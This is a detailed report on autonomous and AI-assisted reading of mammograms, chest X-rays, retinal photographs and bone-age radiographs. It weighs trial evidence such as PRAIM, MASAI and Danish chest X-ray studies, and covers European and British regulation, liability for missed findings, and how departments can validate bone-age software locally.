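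PRAIM analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, whom 12 German sites screened between July 2021 and February 2023. (This number does appear in the paper, contrary to what The Next Web writes. The larger figure of 463,094 includes women whom the researchers later excluded.) The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the viewer, and in 59 per cent of AI-supported examinations only one did.

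The viewer tagged 57 per cent of all examinations as normal. If a radiologist called an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it as highly suspicious, its "safety net" alerted the radiologist.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI (260,739 women) | Without AI (201,079 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
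| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The published increase of 17.6 per cent in cancers found, with no increase in recalls, is an adjusted result. Without adjustment, the increase in cancers is about 8 per cent and the AI group has more recalls. The researchers had good reason to adjust, because some radiologists habitually switched viewers after the "normal" mammograms, which left more cancers in the comparison group. When the researchers tested their method on simulated data, it corrected this bias. Still, they had to change their analysis plan after the problem was discovered, and a randomised trial would have depended less on a statistical model. Vara's co-founder Stefan Bunk co-wrote the paper.

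The safety net led to the detection of 204 cancers in the AI group. These detections do not support leaving mammograms unread, because the alert works only when a radiologist has read the image.

Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, or one in about 5,800. To find them, they recalled 3,067 women, which is 68 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven in the study as a whole. The researchers calculate that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent above the comparison group's, and its recall rate would have been 15 per cent lower.

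That is a fairly strong argument for Vara, but it counts only cancers that the radiologists found, so it leaves out any that the software and both readers missed. Those cancers show up later, and the researchers planned to look for them after two to three years of follow-up.

The radiologists may also have missed some cancers because of the tag. Among mammograms tagged as normal, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) in the comparison group. Radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, or they may have moved the tagged mammograms that worried them to the other viewer. With only 45 cancers in total, it is also possible, though unlikely, that the difference is due to chance.

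Leaving the tagged mammograms unread would remove 57 per cent of the readings but only about 43 per cent of the reading time, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged mammogram and 67 seconds on each of the others.

### MASAI kept a reader for every mammogram

The Swedish MASAI trial is better evidence on AI-supported screening because it was randomised, but radiologists still read every mammogram in it too. The software marked suspicious areas for them and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

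A programme can therefore save a good deal of work and still have someone look at every image. Vara's approach could save more. If nobody read the 57 per cent of mammograms tagged as normal and one radiologist instead of two read the rest, the number of readings would fall by 78 per cent:

1 − 0.433 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78

The certificate permits that, but PRAIM did not test it.

According to Sánchez, an interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was larger in the full trial. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the last major result, the interval cancers. These are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, so they include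 cancers that screening missed.

There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse, and it narrowly did. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the count, but the trial did not establish that AI lowers the rate.

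The fall in interval cancers was larger for the aggressive subtypes, from 59 to 43. Most of the extra cancers found in MASAI were also small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real benefit. PRAIM's results are less reassuring, because more than half of its extra cancers were abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have harmed the woman.

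### Normal chest X-rays

Since 2022, ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has been certified in Europe to report chest X-rays without a radiologist. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the program signs off the report automatically if it finds no abnormality on an adult's chest X-ray, and all other X-rays go to a radiologist. The referrer receives a report that the X-ray is normal and can open the image, but no one is required to look at it.

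*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested such a program on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in Denmark. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal.

| | Software | Original radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays identified | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Critical X-rays identified | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |

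The software's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the software labeled an X-ray normal only at very high confidence. It also sent 309 of the 429 normal X-rays to a radiologist. A radiologist who reported nearly every X-ray as possibly abnormal would also miss very little.

The program cleared 130 X-rays in all, 120 of them correctly. The other ten, or one in 13 of the X-rays that nobody would have read, were abnormal. Harmless changes also counted as abnormal in this study, however, and only one of the ten missed X-rays was critical.

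A second Danish study, described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), counted harmless changes as unremarkable. It used a commercial program for a purpose outside its approval, on X-rays of 1,961 patients. At a setting that caught 98 per cent of the remarkable X-rays, the program could clear 52.7 per cent of the unremarkable ones, or about a fifth of all X-rays. The program also missed fewer critical findings than the original reports had.

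The researchers then set the program to miss as many X-rays as the reports did, 158 of 1,231, and asked a chest radiologist to grade the mistakes without knowing their source. The program's mistakes were more serious on average. Louis Plesner, who led both studies, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's condition into account. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it reports normal X-rays on its own.

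How safe it is to rely on a cleared X-ray also depends on the patients. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of programs that sort normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The table uses their published counts, some of which they calculated from reported percentages.

| Source of the X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays identified | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
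|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (2023 study) | 9% | 99.1% | 1 in 13 |
| Dutch hospitals | 53% | 92.0% | 1 in 49 |
| Health screening in South Korea | 43% | 97.2% | 1 in 140 |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
| General population in India | 99.8% | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |

The program in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because only 0.3 per cent of all the X-rays were. In the Danish hospitals, 72 per cent of X-rays were abnormal. A much more sensitive program cleared few of them, but a far higher share of those it cleared were abnormal. The studies defined "abnormal" differently, which explains part of the gap. Still, a hospital can't expect the error rate among X-rays cleared at a screening service to apply to its own patients.

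The review's largest study of routine use is by the same Moscow team. It covers 575,549 preventive X-rays, of which the software cleared 54.8 per cent, and reports no false alarms. That is hard to believe. Judging by the counts, the team appears to have treated every X-ray the software didn't clear as truly abnormal. The number of abnormal X-rays the software cleared is more useful: 290 out of about 315,000, or roughly one in 1,100. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. Their figures give some support for using it in preventive screening, but don't justify using it in hospitals.

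A correct report of "normal" can also mislead. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray shows nothing. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend one. An automatic report leaves that decision to the referrer, who may take "normal" to mean that no further tests are needed. Nash and colleagues also worry that radiologists could lose their sense of what a normal chest looks like if they see only abnormal ones.

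Few places seem to use ChestLink without a radiologist. Oxipit's *Knowledge hub* names Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania that takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month. The software reports "up to 80%" of the clinic's routine, healthy X-rays by itself. A Norwegian health trust began a pilot in 2025, and the laboratory and imaging company Unilabs chose to introduce the software in Portugal first, for triage and second reading.

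Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018 and still has a physician validate every report, because it understands Dutch and European law to require this. According to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, tests on about 20,000 X-rays showed that ChestLink could clear 15 to 20 per cent of them while catching 99.9 per cent of the abnormal ones. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year and used to spend three to four minutes on each, so full autonomy could save it between 170 and 310 hours a year. That is at least eleven times what a median department would save by no longer viewing bone-age images. UK law currently requires a human signatory, so hospitals there can't use the software autonomously.

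### Results that go to another clinician

Software for diabetic eye disease worked without a human reader before ChestLink or Vara did. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs taken in primary care for damage from diabetes. No clinician interprets the photographs. If the program finds more than mild damage, the patient goes to an eye specialist, who examines the eye. Otherwise the patient has another photograph in a year.

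The program replaced an eye specialist's reading, since radiologists never read these photographs. An unnecessary referral means an extra appointment for the patient, but wrongly clearing a patient is worse because nobody may check their eyes again for a year. The program also doesn't check for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma.

Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 and over. The software scores each X-ray. If the score exceeds a threshold the screening programme has chosen, a health worker asks for a sputum sample, and a laboratory test shows whether the person has the disease. Where there is no radiologist, the radiographer may be the only person who sees the image.

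The laboratory test catches false alarms, so the programme can lower its threshold if it has money for more tests. But a chest X-ray can show many conditions besides tuberculosis. Someone with an enlarged heart could go home with a low tuberculosis score and no mention of the heart, much as a child could get a correct bone age and no mention of a dysplasia. AI reading is still an improvement where the X-ray would otherwise go unread.

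Emergency departments use fracture software differently, because the clinician who acts on the result also looks at the image. Doctors and nurse practitioners there have long treated patients based on their own reading of the X-ray, hours or days before the formal report. The software helps them by marking suspected fractures. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence said in 2025 that hospitals could use four such programs while researchers gather more evidence.

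This is AI-assisted reading by someone with less training in reading images than a radiologist, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that less experienced readers find it harder to reject a false mark. The later radiology report is therefore an important safeguard, because the patient can be called back if the radiologist finds a fracture that the clinician and the software both missed. If a hospital classes the image as "auto reported", as Birmingham does with certain examinations, there is no later radiology report.

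### Why bone age is different

The table compares these uses with a bone age that goes straight to the endocrinologist.

| Examination | Who sees the image | What the output triggers | What confirms or corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram cleared as normal | No radiologist | An invitation to the next screening round | Symptoms, or the next mammogram |
| Chest X-ray cleared as normal | The referrer, if she opens it | A normal report | Symptoms, or a later scan |
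| Retinal photograph | The person who takes it | A referral, or another photograph in a year | The eye specialist's examination, or next year's photograph |
| Tuberculosis X-ray | Sometimes only the radiographer | A sputum test, or no further test | The laboratory result, or later symptoms |
| Emergency X-ray for a fracture | The emergency clinician | Treatment or discharge | The later radiology report |
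| Hand radiograph for bone age | The endocrinologist, if she opens it | A number for use in diagnosis and treatment | Her knowledge of the child, or the next radiograph |

Most of these programs look for signs of a single disease, as the retinal program and the tuberculosis software do. ChestLink is the exception, because it classes an X-ray as normal only if the image shows none of 75 findings. That may be why it can clear so few X-rays in hospitals where most patients are ill.

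When the software finds something, a further test often confirms the result. An eye specialist sees the patients whom the retinal software refers, and a laboratory tests people with high tuberculosis scores. Nobody examines the people the software clears, so their safety depends on how rarely it misses disease and how few of them have it. Screening suits autonomous AI because few of the people screened have the disease. In PRAIM, screening detected cancer in only six women in 1,000, so even poor software would have been right about most of the women it cleared.

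Bone age rating is just as narrow a task, but it otherwise fits the pattern poorly. Every child examined gets a number that a doctor may act on, and no second test confirms it. The children are also not a healthy population. In the English review, 6.4 per cent of the reports mentioned another abnormality, though few of these pointed to an unsuspected diagnosis. By comparison, PRAIM's radiologists found cancer in 0.6 per cent of women.

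To leave hand radiographs unread on the same terms as mammograms, a department would need a second program that recognises a clearly normal hand. Developers could find plenty of normal hands to train it on, but testing it would be harder. Even if the program missed none of 300 abnormal hands, its true miss rate could be as high as 1 per cent. If 6.4 per cent of hand radiographs are abnormal, it would take about 4,700 radiographs to find 300 abnormal hands. A median department would need more than 15 years to collect that many, so hospitals would have to pool their images.

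Bone age came first. Visiana began selling BoneXpert in 2009, nine years before IDx-DR was authorised, and some of its users have since stopped looking at the images. Oxipit calls ChestLink the world's first autonomous tool for reporting normal chest X-rays, Vara claims the first for mammograms, and The Next Web describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. These later claims can all be true if read narrowly, because BoneXpert measures maturity and neither makes a diagnosis nor declares an image normal, but software was already issuing results in place of a human reader.

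### Drafted reports in the United States

In the United States, the largest recent change has been in software that drafts the whole report. This is still AI-assisted reading, because a radiologist views the image, corrects the draft and signs it. But a radiologist who signs drafts with little checking would come close to leaving the reading to the software.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of the large American practice Radiology Partners, announced in November 2026 that its models had drafted nearly 8 million reports by 22 October, about 6.3 million on X-rays and 1.7 million on CT scans. They were drafting more than 37,000 a day, a rate that would cover about a quarter of the 55 million examinations Radiology Partners' network reads each year. The models are still investigational. Radiologists use them under a research protocol, and Mosaic may not sell them in the United States.

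The Food and Drug Administration gave its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to Mosaic's chest X-ray model in March 2026 and later to First Read, a similar product from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)). The agency more readily clears software that points to findings. In September 2026 it cleared a program that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays and is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks (Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026)).

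By Mosaic's own figures, reviewers found no errors in 91.2 per cent of its draft chest X-ray reports, compared with 83.0 per cent of radiologists' original reports. The company says its models increased detection of 50 important conditions by about 40 per cent on average. But the reviewers looked at cases in which the draft, the original report or both had mentioned a finding, so findings that both missed were not counted. The 40 per cent figure includes findings the models added but does not subtract those they overlooked.

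The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a large study of unedited AI reports on chest X-rays. Readers accepted 70.5 per cent of the AI reports and 73.3 per cent of radiologists' reports. They noted missed findings in 18.5 per cent of the AI reports and 17.8 per cent of the radiologists'. On these figures, the software is slightly worse than a radiologist, but the difference is small enough that a busy radiologist might stop checking its reports.

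Radiologists at Northwestern University edited AI drafts of their X-ray reports before signing them. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 reports written with drafts from the hospital's own model to the same number written before the model was available. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists changed about 31 per cent of the draft's words in the typical chest report and 63 per cent in reports on other body parts, though some of those changes were surely matters of style. They later had to correct 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones. Only 12 radiologists read the chest X-rays and 15 the others, and they had used the drafts for less than six months.

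Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, wants AI to read mammograms first, with a radiologist involved only if it finds something abnormal, according to Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*. This is close to what Vara's certificate permits in Europe. Katz says regulation is the obstacle. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death".

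Futurism supports Suhail by citing a Stanford study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which AI tools built on general-purpose models described findings on chest X-rays they had never been given. That is a good reason not to let such models read images unsupervised. The study is less relevant to a program built only for mammograms, and PRAIM's 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged images are a better starting point for judging Katz's proposal.

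## What do the rules allow, and who answers for a missed finding?

In the United Kingdom, a trained person must evaluate every radiograph, so a hospital may not leave a hand image to software alone. The US regulator has cleared bone-age programs as aids for radiologists. BoneXpert's European instructions let the program replace the human rating, but each country's radiation law determines whether someone must still look at the bones. If nobody does and a disease is missed, the hospital is the party most likely to be liable. This is partly a prediction, because courts have dealt with very few cases involving medical AI.

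### Intended use

The manufacturer of a medical device has to state its intended use, which covers what the device does, for which patients, and who will use it. The evidence has to support that use, and permission to sell the device covers only that use. A company could therefore sell the same algorithm as a replacement for the reader or as an aid, depending on which use it claims and can support with evidence.

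Visiana's instructions give BoneXpert's purpose as an "autonomous determination of bone age" that "can replace the conventional manual rating". In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared MediAI-BA, from the South Korean company Crescom, for a more limited role, "to aid in the analysis of bone age assessment", and stated that its results "should not be relied upon alone by pediatric radiologists to make diagnostic decisions".

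| | BoneXpert (Europe) | MediAI-BA (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Health professionals, including endocrinologists and nurses | Paediatric radiologists |
| Range | Bone age 0 to 19 for boys, 0 to 18 for girls | Patients aged 2 to 18 |
| Noonan syndrome, congenital adrenal hyperplasia | Included | Excluded |
| Skeletal dysplasia | The program may reject severe cases, which a radiologist should then assess | Excluded |
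| Unusual bone shapes | Left to the program's self-validation | Excluded |

The exclusions in the right-hand column matter as much as the warning. MediAI-BA is not for hands with "anatomical variations or notable abnormalities", and someone has to look at the radiograph to know whether it shows any. That rules out exception-only reading and sending the bone age straight to the referrer. Even AI rating with image check is doubtful under the American wording, because the radiologist accepts the bone age without rating the hand.

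This caution carried over from an earlier product. A company using the FDA's usual route, called 510(k), has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Crescom chose EFAI BAPXR, a bone-age program whose clearance has the same sentence about not relying on the results alone. Both belong to a category of software that processes images "for the purposes of interpretation by a trained practitioner", according to Innolitics' *QIH · Automated Radiological Image Processing Software*. To sell autonomous bone-age software in the United States, a company would probably need the De Novo route for new kinds of device, which IDx-DR took in 2018.

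Crescom nevertheless tested its program as a standalone reader. On 600 American radiographs, the program's ratings differed from those of four human evaluators by 0.026 years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and 89 per cent were within half a year. This test provides some of the standalone proof that Thodberg and colleagues want from regulators, but the FDA's published summary reports no tests on poor images. It also describes no test of radiologists using the program.

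The FDA is just as strict about other examinations. In May 2026 it cleared MammoSightAI, which moves suspicious mammograms up the radiologist's work list. By definition, a program in its category "does not remove cases from a reading queue" (Innolitics' *MammoSightAI*), so it could not do what Vara's certificate permits in Europe. The FDA cleared the American version of BoneView in a category for fracture software, for which it specifies that the clinical user makes the main decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

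These limits apply to what a company may sell and advertise. American doctors can generally use a cleared device in ways its label does not cover, but if a department went against the label by no longer viewing the images and a child was harmed, the department would have to defend that choice itself.

A licence can also be narrower than the intended use. Visiana's instructions list "legal purposes" and sport as non-medical uses of BoneXpert, but its licence forbids using the program to assess the age of asylum seekers.

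### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For most class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the rules. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to certify devices) has to check the evidence. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, and its class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Vara's mammography software is class IIb. BoneView, including its bone-age function, is class IIa and supplies "preliminary data" to help clinicians, according to Gleamer's *Privacy policy and Product Information*.

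BoneXpert is in class I under the older Medical Device Directive, according to both the Royal College of Radiologists and Grand Challenge's *Radiology*, a register of AI products on the European market. It makes the boldest claim of these bone-age products, that it needs no expert supervision, but has had the lightest official check. Because it is in class I, no notified body had to approve that claim.

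That does not make the claim wrong, and outside researchers have tested BoneXpert more than most radiology software. But users may read too much into the CE mark. In the survey by Thodberg and colleagues, 56 per cent of the respondents who had handed the rating over to BoneXpert named regulatory conformance as a main reason for trusting it. (The option also mentioned the company's quality assurance system, so some may have had that in mind.)

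The check is due to become stricter. A letter from DQS, a German notified body, gives 31 December 2028 as the deadline for devices that did not need a notified body under the old directive but need one now. Until then, manufacturers can keep selling these devices under certain conditions, including that they make no significant change to a device's design or purpose. To keep describing BoneXpert as autonomous after that date, Visiana will need a notified body to accept the evidence for that claim.

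Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard a result and stop the system. A medical device with AI counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The requirement was postponed and will apply to such devices from 2 August 2028, The Next Web reports.

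Article 14 does not require a person to view every result, and it lets the degree of oversight vary with the risk and the system's autonomy. Vara argues that it meets the requirement by monitoring each site's results. That is a reasonable reading, but no court has ruled on whether such monitoring is enough. It also would not help a woman whose cancer the software had missed. The Act largely exempts systems already on sale when the duty begins, unless their design later changes significantly, so an unchanged BoneXpert could remain outside it for years.

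### The duty to evaluate each radiograph

A hospital that can buy the software under device law must still follow radiation law once it has exposed a patient to X-rays. A 2013 EU directive makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure, including the evaluation of the result. Each member state writes this into its own law, which helps explain why a Lithuanian clinic lets ChestLink report normal chest X-rays while Leiden has a physician validate every report from the same program.

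British law is clearer. *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, an NHS guide for developers from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, explains that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an exposure. AI "cannot replace human decision making and should only support it". The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services in England, enforces the regulations there. The service's January 2023 guide for hospitals, which it attributes to the CQC, contains the same rule.

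British hospitals can still use BoneXpert. The Royal College's register lists it as in clinical use at Greater Glasgow and Clyde since January 2022, at two west London hospitals since March 2022, and in Cornwall and Devon. The program may supply the bone age as long as a trained person evaluates the radiograph.

As in Birmingham, that person need not be a radiologist, although some of the surveyed users thought the law required one. An endocrinologist can do the evaluation if the hospital has trained and authorised her to do it and she records her findings. She has to evaluate the image itself, and reading the bone age off a result sheet would not count. In practice, British law therefore does not allow the part of exception-only reading in which no one views the image, and it allows "referrer acts on AI output" only if the referrer also evaluates the image.

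Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, describes a possible way round this in *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025). It reports that a panel at a British imaging conference agreed that the regulations don't currently permit autonomous reporting unless certain conditions are met. If a radiologist can sign off the automatic report and the hospital has robust quality assurance, Oxipit writes, "the concerns seem to fade". That depends on what the radiologist does before signing. Opening the image makes it AI-assisted reading, but signing a batch of reports unseen means taking responsibility for evaluations that nobody made.

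The Care Quality Commission's inspectors deal mainly with the hospital. In *Machine learning in diagnostic and screening services*, the commission found that most suppliers of machine learning software would not need to register with it, because only those that deliver clinical activity themselves have to. A company whose software issued final reports might be closer to delivering clinical activity than one whose software marks suspicious areas.

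### Who is liable when nobody looked?

Suppose BoneXpert correctly estimates the bone age of an eight-year-old girl who is short for her age, and nobody looks at the radiograph, which shows a short fourth metacarpal, a possible sign of Turner syndrome. She is diagnosed with the syndrome at 12, and her parents sue over the four years of treatment she missed.

The parents would normally have to prove harm, fault, and a causal link between the two. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review of Romanian practice, lists these three elements for a claim against a radiologist. The causal link may be the hardest to prove, because the parents would need to show that a competent viewer would probably have noticed the short bone and recommended a chromosome test, and that earlier treatment would have made their daughter taller. A short fourth metacarpal is also common in healthy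 girls, so a defence expert could say that many radiologists would have let it pass.

Fault depends on which of the four parties should have done something differently.

| Party | The case against it | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Referrer | She ordered the radiograph and decided on treatment without opening it | Nobody had trained her or asked her to search it for disease |
| Hospital | It had a duty to arrange an evaluation, and it answers for its employees | Its written procedure gave the task to the referrer |
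| Radiology department | It set up the workflow, knowing that the program does not look for disease | No radiologist received the image |
| Manufacturer | Its instructions do not warn that an accepted image may show disease | The bone age was right, and the program does not claim to diagnose |

In Britain the hospital has the weakest defence, because the missing evaluation breaches the radiation rules. It could pass part of the blame to the referrer if its procedures made the referrer responsible, as Birmingham's do for certain "auto reported" examinations, but it would usually still pay for the negligence of its own staff. An endocrinologist in private practice who uploads radiographs to BoneXpert's browser version has no hospital to pay for her negligence. She is the referrer and also chose the workflow, and there may be no radiology department involved.

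The department might argue that it followed an accepted practice. English courts generally do not find a doctor negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided the practice has a logical basis. A lawyer could cite the BoneXpert survey, in which 17 of 97 radiologists no longer looked at the image, as evidence of such a body. The other side could reply that the paper reporting the survey encourages radiologists to keep looking, and that not looking breaks British rules.

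*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a legal analysis for the UK and Ireland, found that courts have so far seemed reluctant to hold software developers liable for healthcare AI. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, and that the cause of an error is hard to prove when nobody can see how a program reached its result. This is less of a problem with BoneXpert, because an expert witness could check the annotated image bone by bone.

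The manufacturer would be more exposed to liability if the bone age itself were wrong. European law makes producers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. A revised directive, which member states must apply to new products from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. But one large error does not prove a defect, because Visiana's published RMSE already implies some differences of more than a year. The company's assurance that every result is safe would be harder to defend if a result had led to a child receiving the wrong treatment.

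Radiologists are divided over who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41 per cent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Both answers hold the radiologist at least partly responsible, so neither fits an image that no radiologist has opened.

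The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists several proposals for who should be liable, including the manufacturer and the hospital jointly, the manufacturer and the government jointly, and the manufacturer alone when AI works autonomously. The college wants the national commission on AI regulation that the UK government set up in 2025 to lead a public deliberation on these proposals. The deliberation would also cover whether a doctor could one day be negligent for not using AI.

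Holding only the manufacturer liable would solve little in the Turner case, though it sounds natural for autonomous software. The program performed its own task correctly, but the hospital mistakenly treated that task as the whole reading.

### Jurors and the doctor who disagrees with AI

If a radiologist does open the image, the AI output becomes evidence for or against her. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor. In each story, an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favor a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard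 care.

That experiment concerned treatment. In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran one on radiology, in which mock jurors judged a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if AI had found the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. They were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

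Such verdicts would give radiologists a legal reason to agree with the software, on top of the psychological ones. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently in the PACS, so a radiologist who wrongly rejects one leaves a visible record of her mistake. If she changes the program's bone age of 8 years 6 months to 7 years and is wrong, the program's figure will be on file. Accepting that figure is safer for her, but not always for the child. A department could reduce this pressure by recording why radiologists override the software and how often the overrides prove right.

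The results may not apply in England, where judges decide almost all negligence claims, or in several European countries where court-appointed experts have great influence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the American pattern extends to legal systems where these experts are influential.

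All three experiments involve a doctor who received AI advice and made a decision, so they offer little guidance on an image that no doctor opened. Jurors might forgive a radiologist who never received the image, or they might be angrier with a hospital that had decided nobody needed to look at it.

### Professional bodies and their critics

The Royal College of Radiologists calls autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but accepts that it could play a larger role in time. It proposes that regulators ask for more evidence the more autonomous a program is and the more its output could affect patients. In a poll the college commissioned, 80 per cent of respondents supported some use of AI in radiology if clinicians oversaw it sufficiently. The college's members worry about accuracy and liability. Few departments have seen AI reduce their workload. In the college's 2024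 census, 56 per cent reported no effect and 37 per cent an increase.

Other British groups hold similar views. The Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* reports that people consulted on the future rules wanted clinicians to keep responsibility for clinical judgement. Patients and the public were split on liability.

The American College of Radiology has been sceptical for longer. In a June 2020 letter to the FDA, the College and RSNA doubted that the agency could assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and monitoring. They wanted experience with physician-supervised AI to come first. In a 2019 statement on ethics, the College, the European Society of Radiology and other societies had said that radiologists would remain ultimately responsible for patients' care.

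All these bodies represent people whose work autonomous software would take over, so their arguments need a close look. But their demand for evidence is sound, because most radiology software has never had a trial in which no person read the images.

The best argument against requiring a human check is that the check is often weaker than it looks, as Thodberg and colleagues argue and the mammography experiments suggest. A rule that requires a signature on every report can hide that software is making the decision. Vara and Oxipit add that some examinations are so likely to be normal that a radiologist's time would do more good elsewhere.

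These arguments are strong for the bone-age number but not for the search for disease, which no bone-age program does. A human check of the bones, though unreliable, is still the only check for disease.

Payment also keeps people involved. In the United States, Medicare pays separately for taking a radiograph and for interpreting it, and a physician has to write an interpretation to claim the second fee. A hospital that let software report bone ages alone would lose that income. Payers can change this, as they have in retinal screening, where autonomous image analysis has had its own American billing code since 2021. Payment seems to matter less in Europe, where only 2 per cent of BoneXpert's surveyed users gave it as a reason for having a radiologist look at the image.

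## How can a department check that its way of using the tool is safe?

A department can use about 60 of its own hand radiographs to check whether a bone-age program generally agrees with its raters. Most departments take too few hand radiographs to find out alone how often the program makes rare, serious errors, or how often an unread image shows disease.

Departments have more advice on these checks than experience with them. The American College of Radiology (2026) has approved its first set of recommendations for departments that use AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. *Artificial intelligence implementation in pediatric radiology* (2026) warns that most guidance concentrates on adults, though the college's document includes some conditions for children. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic, which has put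 17 of its own algorithms into use, found few published reports of practical experience with monitoring.

### Testing on local images

Before relying on the program, the department should run it on radiographs from its own archive. The American College of Radiology recommends using images of varying quality from different machines and agreeing in advance on what result would be good enough. For children, the department should also state which age groups the test covers. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue that even a department without data scientists can do this.

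The test should cover the children the department sees, including those with poor-quality images or known disorders, whom *A comparison of two artificial intelligence-based methods for assessing bone age* excluded.

Martin and colleagues recommend comparing the program with the average of at least three raters. If the program's own error is 0.38 years and each rater's scatter is 0.6, the expected RMSE against three raters is

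√(0.38² + 0.6²/3) ≈ 0.51 years

Against a single rater it would be 0.71. The three raters should work without seeing the program's result, each other's ratings or the child's age. If each spends three minutes per hand, 60 hands take a combined nine hours. The department would then know the average difference between the program's results and the panel's, give or take about seven weeks, which is precise enough to detect a consistent offset like the 0.43 years in Johannesburg.

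A department also needs to test whether the program rejects unsuitable images. Martin and colleagues list inputs that could mislead a bone-age program, including a radiograph with black and white reversed, two hands in one image and a hand with missing fingers. The department can send the program a few of these, along with a chest X-ray.

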